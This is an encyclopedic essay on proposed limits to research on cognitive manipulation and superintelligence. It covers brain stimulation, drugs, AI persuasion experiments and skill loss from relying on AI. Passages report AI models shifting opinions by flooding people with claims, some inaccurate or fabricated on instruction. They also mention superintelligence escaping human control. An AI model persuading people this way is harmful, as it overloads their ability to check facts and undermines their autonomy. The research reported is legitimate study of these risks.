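# Ethical limits on research into manipulating or replacing human cognitive capacity

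## What the proposed limits cover

Some ethicists, officials and scientists think that governments should restrict or ban certain research because of how its results could affect human thinking. Some of their proposals cover research that would let someone control how other people think or choose, whether through a drug, a brain implant or persuasive software. These limits would protect people's control over their own decisions. Other proposals cover research on artificial intelligence (AI) meant to surpass human cognitive ability. They would protect people from systems that could take their work, escape their control or, in the gravest forecasts, kill them. Because the two kinds of ban serve different purposes, someone could support one and reject the other.

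China's National Science and Technology Ethics Commission issued its non-binding *Ethics Guidelines for Brain-Computer Interface Research* in 2024. They cover brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that exchange signals directly between a brain and a computer. Where a BCI enhances healthy people, the commission wants researchers to avoid "replacing or weakening human decision-making capabilities" until the technology has proved better than humans and society has agreed to it. It also wants them to avoid research that significantly interferes with a person's autonomy or blurs their self-awareness, and it names no condition that would lift this second limit.

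The nonprofit Future of Life Institute published a blunter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. Its signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supports building it. They range from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Both texts make permission depend on technical proof and public agreement, but neither names a body to judge whether those conditions have been met.

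### Research, development and use

Research seeks knowledge, development turns knowledge into a working device or system, and use applies the result to people. A legislature can prohibit any of these. For manipulative AI, the European Union chose to prohibit use. Its general law on AI, the AI Act, has banned harmful manipulation since 2 February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists four conditions that must all hold: someone markets an AI system, puts it into service or uses it; the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques; their aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour; and significant harm follows or is reasonably likely to.

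According to the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, research into how people respond to AI-driven subliminal or deceptive stimuli remains legal, because the EU AI Act does not apply to systems that exist solely for scientific research and development. A separate exclusion covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, so a company's engineers may also test manipulative functions in the laboratory. *Recital 25* of the Act explains that the law should respect freedom of science and should not undermine research.

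Researchers covered by the exclusion must still follow data protection law and the ethical standards of their profession. The exclusion for work done before a product is marketed does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so a firm that tried a subliminal technique on shoppers while developing a product could not rely on it. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) adds that a demonstration on a research group's website can count as an AI system under the Act. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority to interpret the Act.

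A ban on use suits manipulation fairly well, since most of the harm comes from applying a technique to people who have not agreed to it. But the ban leaves the knowledge in circulation. Findings about which stimuli escape notice help both manipulators and the people who design safeguards, so this is dual-use research, meaning its results serve both harmful and beneficial ends.

Superintelligence fits this scheme less well. Developers learn what a large AI model can do by training one, so experimenting and manufacturing are largely the same act. The harms that the Future of Life Institute lists include loss of control and human extinction, and a system that escaped control could cause them before anyone offered it for sale. The Statement therefore applies to development, since a rule that applied only from the point of sale would come too late. Its wording leaves safety research lawful because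 that research is needed to establish the scientific consensus on which lifting the ban depends. It is less clear how much of the research scientists can do without building superintelligence itself.

### Grades of restriction

A research restriction is any rule that limits what scientists may study. The mildest is ethics review, in which a committee examines a project before it starts and may demand changes or refuse permission, but the topic itself stays open to research. China's brain-computer interface (BCI) guidelines rely mainly on ethics review. They require researchers to carry the burden of proof before the committee, obtain written consent, and let participants withdraw at any stage.

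Refusing public funding leaves the research legal, and the effect depends on who pays for the field. A laboratory that relies on government grants may have to close the project, whereas a company training AI models with its own capital may be barely affected. Limits on publication allow the research but restrict who learns the results. They directly address the dual-use problem, but they also prevent scientists without access to the results from checking them.

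A moratorium stops the work until a set date or until stated conditions are met. The Statement on Superintelligence proposes a moratorium by this definition, and the AI Safety Newsletter calls it one, although the Statement uses the word "prohibition". A moratorium whose conditions are very hard to meet differs little in practice from a permanent ban.

A criminal ban punishes people for doing the research. It needs the most exact wording, because scientists must be able to tell beforehand whether an experiment is a crime. A guideline can ask researchers not to "blur" self-awareness and trust them to interpret the word sensibly, but a prosecutor would struggle to apply it. Drafters commonly avoid such vagueness in two ways. A general-purpose criterion bans things according to the purpose they serve, without naming particular substances or devices. A proxy threshold limits something measurable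 that stands in for the real concern, such as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model. The criterion requires evidence of intent, while the threshold is easier to check but may not match the real concern.

### What "undermining free will" could mean

Advocates of limits on mind-control research often say that it would undermine free will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018) treats free will as a capacity of rational agents to choose among alternatives, which most philosophers connect closely with moral responsibility. Here the term means the capacity to choose for one's own reasons in a way that makes one responsible. Philosophers disagree about what this capacity requires, and much of the disagreement concerns determinism, the thesis that earlier events fix everything that happens. The encyclopedia's discussion of compatibilism identifies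 two ways determinism might threaten freedom. It might mean that nobody could ever have done otherwise, and it might also mean that nobody is the ultimate source of what she does.

Suppose an employer gives its staff headsets that, without their knowledge, reduce any reluctance to work overtime. A tired woman with a child waiting at home puts hers on and agrees to stay late.

Compatibilists hold that a choice can be free even if earlier events caused it, as long as it comes about in the right way, usually through the person's own weighing of reasons. On this view, the headset undermines her freedom because it cuts the connection between her reasons and her answer. Her ordinary choices have causes too, so being caused does not by itself make her answer unfree. Compatibilist freedom comes in degrees, and an experimenter could in principle measure the loss by checking whether she still refuses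 when she has very good reasons to.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) uses the term "global manipulation" for the wholesale reprogramming of a person's mental states. This case is awkward for compatibilists because the victim might reason flawlessly from values that someone else installed, yet most people judge her unfree. Opponents of compatibilism argue from this judgment that if she is unfree, so is anyone in a deterministic world, since their values also came from causes outside them. Compatibilists can reply that it matters how a person came by her values, but they must then explain which histories are acceptable, since ordinary upbringing also installs values.

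Libertarians about free will (not the political kind) believe that people make free choices and that determinism would rule them out. In their view, a headset that guaranteed the woman's consent would destroy her freedom, because she could no longer refuse and her employer would be the source of the act. If the headset only made consent more likely, she might still choose freely, though she would be less likely to refuse. Libertarians can therefore draw a sharp line at guaranteed consent, but to object to weaker influence they need something like the compatibilist's concern for reasons.

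Sceptics deny that anyone has the kind of free will that ultimate responsibility would require. They argue that people act as they do because of how they are, and that nobody can have entirely made herself. Strawson (2011), in *Free will*, finds this reasoning very strong, and observes that the experience of choice convinces many people that they are absolutely responsible, a conviction that no philosophical argument changes. If the sceptics are right, the headset cannot take away the woman's ultimate responsibility, because she never had any. A sceptic can still condemn the employer for deceiving her and altering her mind without her permission.

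So "undermining free will" means a different injury under each theory except one, under which there is no injury. All three philosophers could still support a rule against the headset if it protected mental integrity, the claimed right not to have one's mind altered without consent. A legislator who wrote the rule that way would not have to decide which theory of free will is correct.

Research can also weaken people's belief in free will without changing their capacity to choose. Shepherd (2015), in *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, reviews the best-known findings. In Benjamin Libet's experiments, volunteers flexed a wrist whenever they liked and noted when they felt the urge. On average, the urge came about 200 milliseconds before the movement, but a brain signal began about 550 milliseconds before it. Chun Siong Soon and colleagues later used brain activity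 to predict whether people would add or subtract two numbers, up to four seconds ahead, with 59.5% accuracy. Shepherd thinks neither result threatens free will, since the early signal may reflect neural noise and the modestly accurate predictions may reflect only a prior leaning.

Shepherd takes unnoticed influences more seriously. When volunteers heard what they believed was a fellow student having a seizure, 85% of those who thought nobody else was listening went to help in time, compared with 31% of those who thought five others were present. Few people would consider the number of bystanders a reason not to help. Shepherd adds that knowing about such influences might help people act more freely. This is plausible, because people can guard against a pressure they know about. The experiment revealed an existing weakness. Any loss of freedom comes from people who exploit it, so an argument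 for banning the research has to show why stopping those people would not be enough.

### Minds that people alter for themselves

Neurotechnology means devices and methods that record or alter the activity of the nervous system, including BCIs. Many people want to use it themselves. Cognitive liberty, the claimed right to change one's own mental states and to refuse having others change them, is therefore an argument both against secretly using a headset to alter someone's mental states and for allowing a student to improve their own memory.

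The student is seeking enhancement, an intervention meant to improve a healthy person's abilities or character rather than treat illness. China's guidelines use this distinction to set extra conditions for "augmentative" BCIs and encourage "restorative" ones, which help patients recover lost functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neuroethics* describes the line between disease and normal function as notoriously difficult to draw, though some cases are clear enough. Doctors prescribe methylphenidate for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and healthy students take the same drug to study. A ban on enhancement research would be hard to apply to methylphenidate, because trials of the treatment also produce knowledge about the enhancement.

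### Manipulation and persuasion

Manipulation here means influencing a person by bypassing or exploiting her reasoning, whereas persuasion means giving her reasons and leaving her to assess them. This definition settles the clear cases of each but leaves much room for argument about those in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the disputed cases with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to change her plans. He might exaggerate the advantages of his own plans, make her feel guilty, nag her, or lead her to doubt her own judgment.

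None of these tactics completely bypasses her reason. When Irving exaggerates, Tonya may reason well from the false premises he gives her. A definition that requires complete bypassing would cover subliminal messages and hypnosis, if they worked as well as popular accounts suggest, but would miss most of what people ordinarily call manipulation. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum instead define manipulation as hidden influence. Their definition covers deception and the exploitation of cognitive biases, but it excludes nagging and guilt trips, which seem manipulative even though they are hard to overlook. Other philosophers define manipulation as trickery or as pressure, and some doubt that any single definition will work.

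The scope of a ban on manipulation research depends heavily on how it defines manipulation. Patients are more likely to accept an operation if the surgeon says that 90% survive than if she says that 10% die. Ethicists disagree about whether a surgeon who deliberately chooses the first wording is manipulating her patients. A broad definition could forbid research on how doctors should explain risks.

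The European Commission emphasizes secrecy and consent. In its view, a language course that uses subliminal techniques is not manipulative if it operates openly and the learner freely agrees. A philosopher who defines manipulation as bypassing reason would have to say that the course manipulates its students even though they consent. The Commission's approach is more useful for regulating laboratories, where consent is already the rule, but it is harder to apply to experiments on hidden influence, because a participant who knows exactly what the influence is may no longer respond to it.

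### Human-level and superhuman AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that performs at about human level across all cognitive domains. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), means AI substantially more capable than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Both terms require breadth, so a chess program that beats every grandmaster is neither AGI nor ASI.

AGI could do a person's job, so much of the concern about economic obsolescence already applies to it. ASI raises the further concern that people could not reliably check or correct a system that out-thinks them. The Statement calls only for a prohibition on superintelligence, so a developer could comply with it and still build AGI. It is doubtful that development would stop there, because many fast copies of a human-level system might do much of the research that leads to a superhuman one.

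The two opening proposals also treat superiority to humans differently. China's commission would let enhancement devices replace human decisions only if they are superior to humans, whereas the signatories of the Statement want a ban because of that superiority. The commission seems to be concerned with whether the machine decides well, while the signatories are concerned with who could still overrule it.

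### Freedom of research

Any prohibition has to overcome a legal presumption in favour of inquiry. Under Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, states undertake to respect the freedom indispensable for scientific research. The same article recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, so a ban on brain-computer interface research would affect paralysed patients as well as scientists. Some constitutions protect research more strongly than the treaty does. Article 5 of Germany's Basic Law declares research free and gives parliament no general power to restrict it, so any restriction must be based on another constitutional value, such as human dignity.

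Article 4 of the Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights allows states to restrict freedom of research, but only by law, in ways compatible with the nature of the right, and solely to promote the general welfare in a democratic society. The UN committee that monitors the treaty added in its General Comment No. 25 (2020) that restrictions must be proportionate and that states should choose the least restrictive effective means. Freedom of research also does not include a right to conduct medical or scientific experiments on people without their free consent, which the companion treaty on civil and political rights forbids. The United States, home to several of the leading AI companies, signed the Covenant in 1977 but never ratified it, so its protection of research has at most moral weight there.

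The restrictions limit this freedom to different degrees. Ethics review mostly enforces rights that participants already have, and refusing funds withholds money that no individual scientist was entitled to. A criminal ban needs a far stronger case. Under the committee's test, a government proposing one would have to explain why review, secrecy or a ban on use could not prevent the same harm.

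## What brain devices, drugs and AI systems do to human thinking

A government wanting to ban research into mind control would need to know how much control existing methods give. Full control would let an operator decide what a person believes or does and reliably bring it about, regardless of her own reasons. The imaginary overtime headset has this power. Researchers have come fairly close to it in mice, for one simple fear. In people, brain stimulation and drugs have changed moods and made some answers to moral questions more or less likely, and AI systems have shifted opinions through ordinary conversation. AI can also weaken a person's thinking without anyone trying to influence her, if she relies on it so much that she loses a skill or never learns one.

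### False memories in mice

A frightened mouse freezes, so researchers can measure its fear of a place by timing how long it stays still there. In *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*, Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu (2014) describe how they used optogenetics, a technique for controlling genetically altered neurons with light, to make mice freeze in a box where nothing had ever hurt them.

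The researchers first had to mark the neurons that represented the box. The mice carried a gene that produces a trigger protein in any neuron that has just been active. The researchers injected a virus into the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, to add a second gene. The trigger protein switches this gene on, which makes the neuron fire under blue light. Doxycycline, a drug in the animals' food, blocks the trigger, so the researchers removed it for a short time to mark only the neurons active then. A given place activates about 2–6% of the dentate gyrus's main cells.

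The mice explored box A while off the drug. The researchers then restored the drug, moved the mice to box B and gave them electric shocks while light from an implanted optical fibre reactivated the box A cells. The mice froze when they were returned to box A but froze very little in an unfamiliar box C, so the procedure had not simply made them more fearful everywhere. The false fear of box A and the real fear of box B each activated about a quarter of the cells in two parts of the amygdala, a region essential for fear memories.

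The false fear was therefore specific to one place, and it outlasted the stimulation. But the researchers attached a shock to a memory the mouse already had rather than creating one from nothing. They also could not tell whether the animal remembered an event or had only learned an association. The procedure weakened a real memory too, since these mice feared box B less than the control mice did. It failed in a neighbouring area called CA1, where a new place activates 40–70% of the cells and the light may not have recreated a distinct pattern.

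According to the review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, the main discoveries about memory cells come almost entirely from research on unpleasant memories. These discoveries don't establish that the same methods could make someone like something, let alone adopt a political belief.

*The future of integrative neuroscience* describes a later experiment on mice by Lau and colleagues. Neurons recruited to a fear memory stay easily excitable for several hours. When the team presented a harmless signal during those hours, some of the same neurons became part of the new memory, and the next day the mice froze at the harmless signal too.

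Repeating the light experiment in a person would require genetically altering her neurons and implanting a fibre in her brain. People can acquire false memories much more easily. Ramirez and colleagues point out that leading questions and deception can distort people's memories of crimes and of their own childhoods, and that people have often recalled such distorted memories under questioning in court or during psychotherapy. The mouse experiments gave scientists much finer control over which memory changed, but the scientists controlled a fear reflex, which is very different from a considered choice.

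### Magnetic and electrical stimulation through the skull

Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) needs no surgery. An operator holds a coil against the scalp, and each magnetic pulse briefly disturbs the brain tissue beneath it. In *TMS affects moral judgment, showing the role of DLPFC and TPJ* (2014), Jeurissen, Sack and colleagues used TMS on volunteers as they decided moral dilemmas. In a typical dilemma, a person can save several people by harming one. Philosophers describe accepting the harm to save more lives as utilitarian.

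The team delivered three pulses, 150 milliseconds apart, at one of four moments in the decision. Pulses to the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, 2.5 seconds into the decision reduced utilitarian answers to "personal" dilemmas, in which the volunteer imagines doing the harm at close quarters. Pulses at the same moment to the right temporoparietal junction, above and behind the ear, reduced utilitarian answers to more remote, "impersonal" dilemmas. With four timings, two brain areas and two kinds of dilemma, an effect could have appeared in any of sixteen combinations, so chance is harder to rule out than it would be with a single prediction.

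Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) is weaker still. Electrodes on the scalp pass a current of one or two milliamperes, which makes neurons slightly more or less likely to fire. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* lists, among other results, an experiment in which 15 minutes of current over the right orbitofrontal cortex, above the eye, raised the amount people gave in a trust game by 15%. In another, current over the right temporoparietal junction made people 6.8% better at noticing that someone was lying.

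*Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2015) reports that electrical brain stimulation changed how volunteers assigned blame. Most people would blame a woman who stirs sugar into a colleague's coffee believing it is poison, because she meant to do harm. Volunteers blamed such failed attempts less after the researchers used a current to raise activity in the left temporoparietal junction and lower it in the right. When the researchers reversed the current, volunteers blamed people more for harms that did occur.

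These effects do not replicate consistently. Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues (2016), in *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, observe that stimulating the right temporo-parietal junction sometimes changes judgments mainly of attempted harm and sometimes mainly of accidental harm. They suspect that the area has several functions and that each experimental design engages a different one. Obeso, Moisa and colleagues (2018), in *A causal role for right temporo-parietal junction in signaling moral conflict*, tried to distinguish between three possible roles for the area, and favour the last: motivation to help, concern for reputation, and detection of a conflict between moral and material values.

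The equipment is also imprecise. Some of the tDCS pads measured 35 square centimetres, too large to confine the current to one small area. The volunteers answered during stimulation or soon after it, so the results are evidence only of a change within a session. An operator could use either method to make one kind of answer somewhat more common in a group, but could not pick the answer a particular person would give. The person would also notice the coil or electrodes on her head, which makes secret use difficult.

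### Electrodes inside the brain

In deep brain stimulation (DBS), surgeons implant electrodes and connect them to a stimulator that sends regular electrical pulses. Doctors use it mainly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, where it eases tremor, stiffness and slowness. Some patients also change in other ways. Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, mentions people with Parkinson's who became hypersexual after the operation and others who reported more apathy.

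Researchers dispute whether the stimulation caused these changes. Patients often cut their medication after surgery, and Parkinson's drugs themselves affect motivation and impulse control. The disease also progresses, and someone who can suddenly walk and cook again may behave differently because her life is better. Randomised trials would help separate these causes, but Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, call the lack of such trials a general weakness of the evidence. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, doubt that trials would fully settle the question. For instance, a trial that compared surgery with drug treatment could not separate the effect of the current from the effects of the operation and of lower drug doses.

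Ethicists have written a lot about the problem, but few studies have measured it. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* covered 77 publications, of which 65 were reviews, commentaries and similar texts, ten were interview studies, and only two were original articles with quantitative data.

The existing measurements are fairly reassuring. In *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*, a clinical team reports that brain stimulation did not significantly alter its patients' values, judging by the activities they preferred. This measure is indirect, since a person can keep the same hobbies and still become more impulsive. According to *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders*, changes in personality or sense of identity are not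 the norm and are usually mild and temporary. Doctors can often deal with them by adjusting the stimulator, so the treatment is largely reversible, although the patient has still had brain surgery.

In psychiatry, the purpose of brain surgery may be to change how a patient thinks. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* makes this point about people whose illness causes constant unwanted thoughts. A patient who no longer checks the stove forty times before leaving home has changed, and she may feel that she is acting on her own wishes for the first time in years. Assessing harm therefore requires asking patients whether they endorse the changes in their personality, not just counting those changes.

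A conventional brain stimulator keeps to the settings a doctor has chosen, while a closed-loop, or adaptive, implant records brain activity and adjusts its output in response. Katherine Scangos and colleagues reported in 2021 that they had treated one woman's severe depression with an adaptive implant. It delivered a few seconds of stimulation when it detected brain activity that accompanied her symptoms, and her depression eased. Because the study had only one patient and no comparison group, it cannot show how well the method works in general.

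In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 30% of the researchers interviewed raised concerns about unwanted effects on personality and identity. One feared that someone could manipulate a patient's personality "either inadvertently or maliciously". Researchers also worried about mania in people treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Mania often feels good, so the patient may not accept that anything is wrong, and her own report is then a poor safeguard.

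Of the methods used in people, deep brain stimulation (DBS) has the strongest direct effect on mood and drive, but the effect is imprecise. A doctor who turns up the current may make a patient more energetic or impulsive, but cannot choose what she will buy or whom she will vote for.

### Drugs tried as moral enhancers

Some psychologists have tested existing drugs as moral enhancers, treatments that would make people behave better towards others. Their best-known candidate was oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported that men who inhaled it entrusted more money to a stranger in an economic game. Carolyn Declerck and colleagues, including one of the 2005 researchers, repeated the test in 2020 with 677 participants and found no general effect on trust.

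Molly Crockett and colleagues reported in 2010 that a single dose of citalopram, a common antidepressant that acts on serotonin, made volunteers less willing to approve of harming one person to save several others. The volunteers also became less likely to punish a greedy partner by rejecting an unfair offer of money. Whether they had improved morally depends on one's ethics, because a utilitarian would consider the first change a change for the worse. The drug acts throughout the brain and wears off, and nobody can aim it at a particular decision. It changed how much weight the volunteers gave to causing harm, but they still decided each case themselves.

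### Conversations with AI systems

Persuasive AI influences people through language rather than by acting directly on the brain. Researchers have measured its effects better than those of any other method, because they can run the same experiment on thousands of consenting people online.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant rated agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. The researchers told the model which side to argue. They measured the effect by comparison with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The average effect across the conditions they tested was 9.4 points. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and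 instructions, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

Many people fear that AI will persuade people by tailoring arguments to their personal details, but in the experiments this added only about 0.4 points. Training a model with ten times the computing power added about 1.6 points. The team also built a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would be most persuasive, and had the AI send that one. This raised a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to about 9, level with a much larger commercial system. Someone could therefore build a persuasive AI without a giant data centre.

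Models were more persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence than when told to use storytelling or appeal to a person's moral values, but they were also less accurate. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to supply facts and evidence, and 78% of the time under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, its accuracy fell slightly but its persuasiveness did not rise. More likely, accuracy fell because a model told to produce many facts runs short of true ones.

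The same research group then compared the persuasiveness of AI and skilled humans in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026; the June 2026 version was titled *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*). The four experiments involved 6,923 people, who held 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions with a human or an AI, without being told which. For comparison, others chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The table shows how far each group of humans moved opinion and how much further AI moved it.

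| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the questions | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the questions; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

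Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Afterwards they made more factual claims, but their results did not improve by a statistically significant amount. Without limits, the AI wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters averaged 54 words and took around 95 seconds. But when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

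Hackenburg and colleagues favour the number of claims as the explanation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed one about 12. The number of claims closely predicted persuasion across humans and machines, and inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones. Participants' sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

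This makes it harder to say whether such persuasion is manipulation. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, an AI that had to argue without evidence or reasoned rebuttal did much worse than one that could use them, which suggests that people respond to the content of what they read. A reader who changes her mind because of evidence is using her reason. But if she cannot screen out falsehoods and receives thirty-seven claims in less time than she would need to check three, her reasoning gives her little protection. Like Tonya, she reasons well from whatever premises the other party supplies. The method seems to both engage reason and overload it, so it is unclear whether it counts as manipulation under a definition that depends on bypassing reason.

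Estimates of how long the effects last vary between studies. In the 2025 experiments, people who had talked with GPT-4o kept between 36% and 42% of the change after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the contest with human experts, 5 to 10 months after they had taken part. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human experts' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up. Still, a change that lasts for months is hard to explain as politeness towards the experimenter. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

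### From opinions to actions

Getting people to change an opinion rating on a survey slider is easier than changing what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, which meant entering a name and email address on an outside website. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another, compared with people who had chatted about a neutral topic.

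Across 15 experimental conditions, the AI's effect on support for a petition had almost no correlation with its effect on signing. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change minds but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already sympathised with the cause, and few people would call encouraging them to sign a form of control.

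Donations followed a similar pattern. In the fourth experiment of the contest with human experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers from a firm that had collected over £800,000 for the charity raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, raised it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

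All these participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, and most people do not spend 14 minutes debating policy with a chatbot. The stakes were also small, and getting a signature or a few pence from someone is weak evidence that AI could change how they vote or whether they take a medicine. Many participants also resisted persuasion, which is not visible in the averages. Of the people who initially opposed the assigned position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the various groups of humans. That is a high rate for a conversation, but roughly half of the opponents were not persuaded.

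### Whether people can defend themselves

The case for a research ban would be weaker if people could protect themselves once they knew about the influence, but the evidence on warnings is mixed. According to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a short general warning before the conversation gives some protection. In *Just the Facts*, telling people outright that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, and their belief in a conspiracy theory still fell by about 9 points. The topics may explain the different results, since people may guard their political views more closely than their views on a conspiracy theory. The warnings were also worded differently.

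People learn from experience to resist an AI assistant's bad advice only when they can find out whether the advice was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave volunteers tricky questions on science, logic and probability, then let them discuss five with an AI assistant. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When volunteers saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the unreliable assistant persuaded volunteers 48% of the time.

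The questions were deliberately hard. In a trial run with two possible answers to each, people got 47% right, about the same as guessing, so the volunteers had little knowledge of their own to rely on. But people also lack such knowledge for many real questions. Someone who asks a chatbot about a pension or a rash may not learn for years whether the answer was good.

In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), spoken conversations with AI shifted people's opinions whether or not the researchers had told the model to argue a case. A legal rule based only on a developer's intention to persuade would not cover such effects, though the EU's ban on harmful manipulation covers effects as well as aims.

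### Loss of skill in medicine

Relying on AI may weaken people in a different way, even if no one is trying to influence them and they make each choice freely. The danger is that they lose the ability to do the work without the AI, and so can no longer tell when to overrule it.

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks inside the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen. The centres used the AI on some days and switched it off on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma,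 a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A fall of that size would matter, because doctors who find more adenomas prevent more cancers. But nobody randomly assigned the doctors to work with AI, and much else may have changed between the autumn and the winter. The later patients were slightly younger, and more of them were men. Younger people have fewer adenomas and men have more, but the drop remained after a statistical adjustment for age and sex. It is harder to rule out that the doctors were busier and more tired, because the study counted 795 procedures in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused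 the decline.

In the same study, the average number of adenomas per patient fell, but not by a statistically significant amount, and the number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, stayed the same. Because the doctors were still using AI on other days, the study could not test whether a few months without it would restore their skill.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* identified this as the only direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians. Stronger designs are possible. For *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), researchers equipped half of one hospital's examination rooms with AI and divided patients equally between the two kinds of room, so they could compare results with and without AI over the same years instead of before and after its introduction. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence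 in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, designed a prospective trial that included doctors with different levels of experience. Experience matters because beginners may fail to acquire a skill that veterans already have and can lose.

Even if the Polish result is correct, it does not show that AI harms patients overall. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points while it was in use. Any loss would fall on patients whose doctor has grown used to the system but has to work without it.

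### Learning with AI

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which some of roughly 1,000 high-school students had unrestricted use of the AI model GPT-4 while practising mathematics. They did 48% better in practice than students who practised without AI, but 17% worse on an exam where AI wasn't available. Other students used a version designed to give hints instead of answers, which largely avoided this loss.

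AI may also reduce people's willingness to keep trying. In one of the experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people worked on reading comprehension problems, about half of them with AI help that the researchers later removed. Those who had used AI then solved fewer problems than the others and skipped more. The same pattern had appeared with mathematics. The drop came as soon as the help was removed, so it may partly reflect annoyance or a change of routine, and later tests would be needed to show a lasting loss of ability.

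Not every trial of AI finds harm. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, some with AI and some without. All then took a test without AI. Students given AI scored higher, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. The advantage lasted among those who used the AI as a tutor but faded among those who had it write for them. AI users spent less time writing and more time reading and looking things up, which may be why they learned more.

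Together with the results for the hint-giving version in the school trial, this suggests that the harm depends on which part of the work the student hands over. Having experts check AI study materials beforehand may also help. In *Verified, not generated* (2026), a university course gave students materials checked in this way. The average benefit was statistically fragile, but the benefit around an important grade boundary was robust. A study that reports only averages may therefore miss both benefits and harms to some students.

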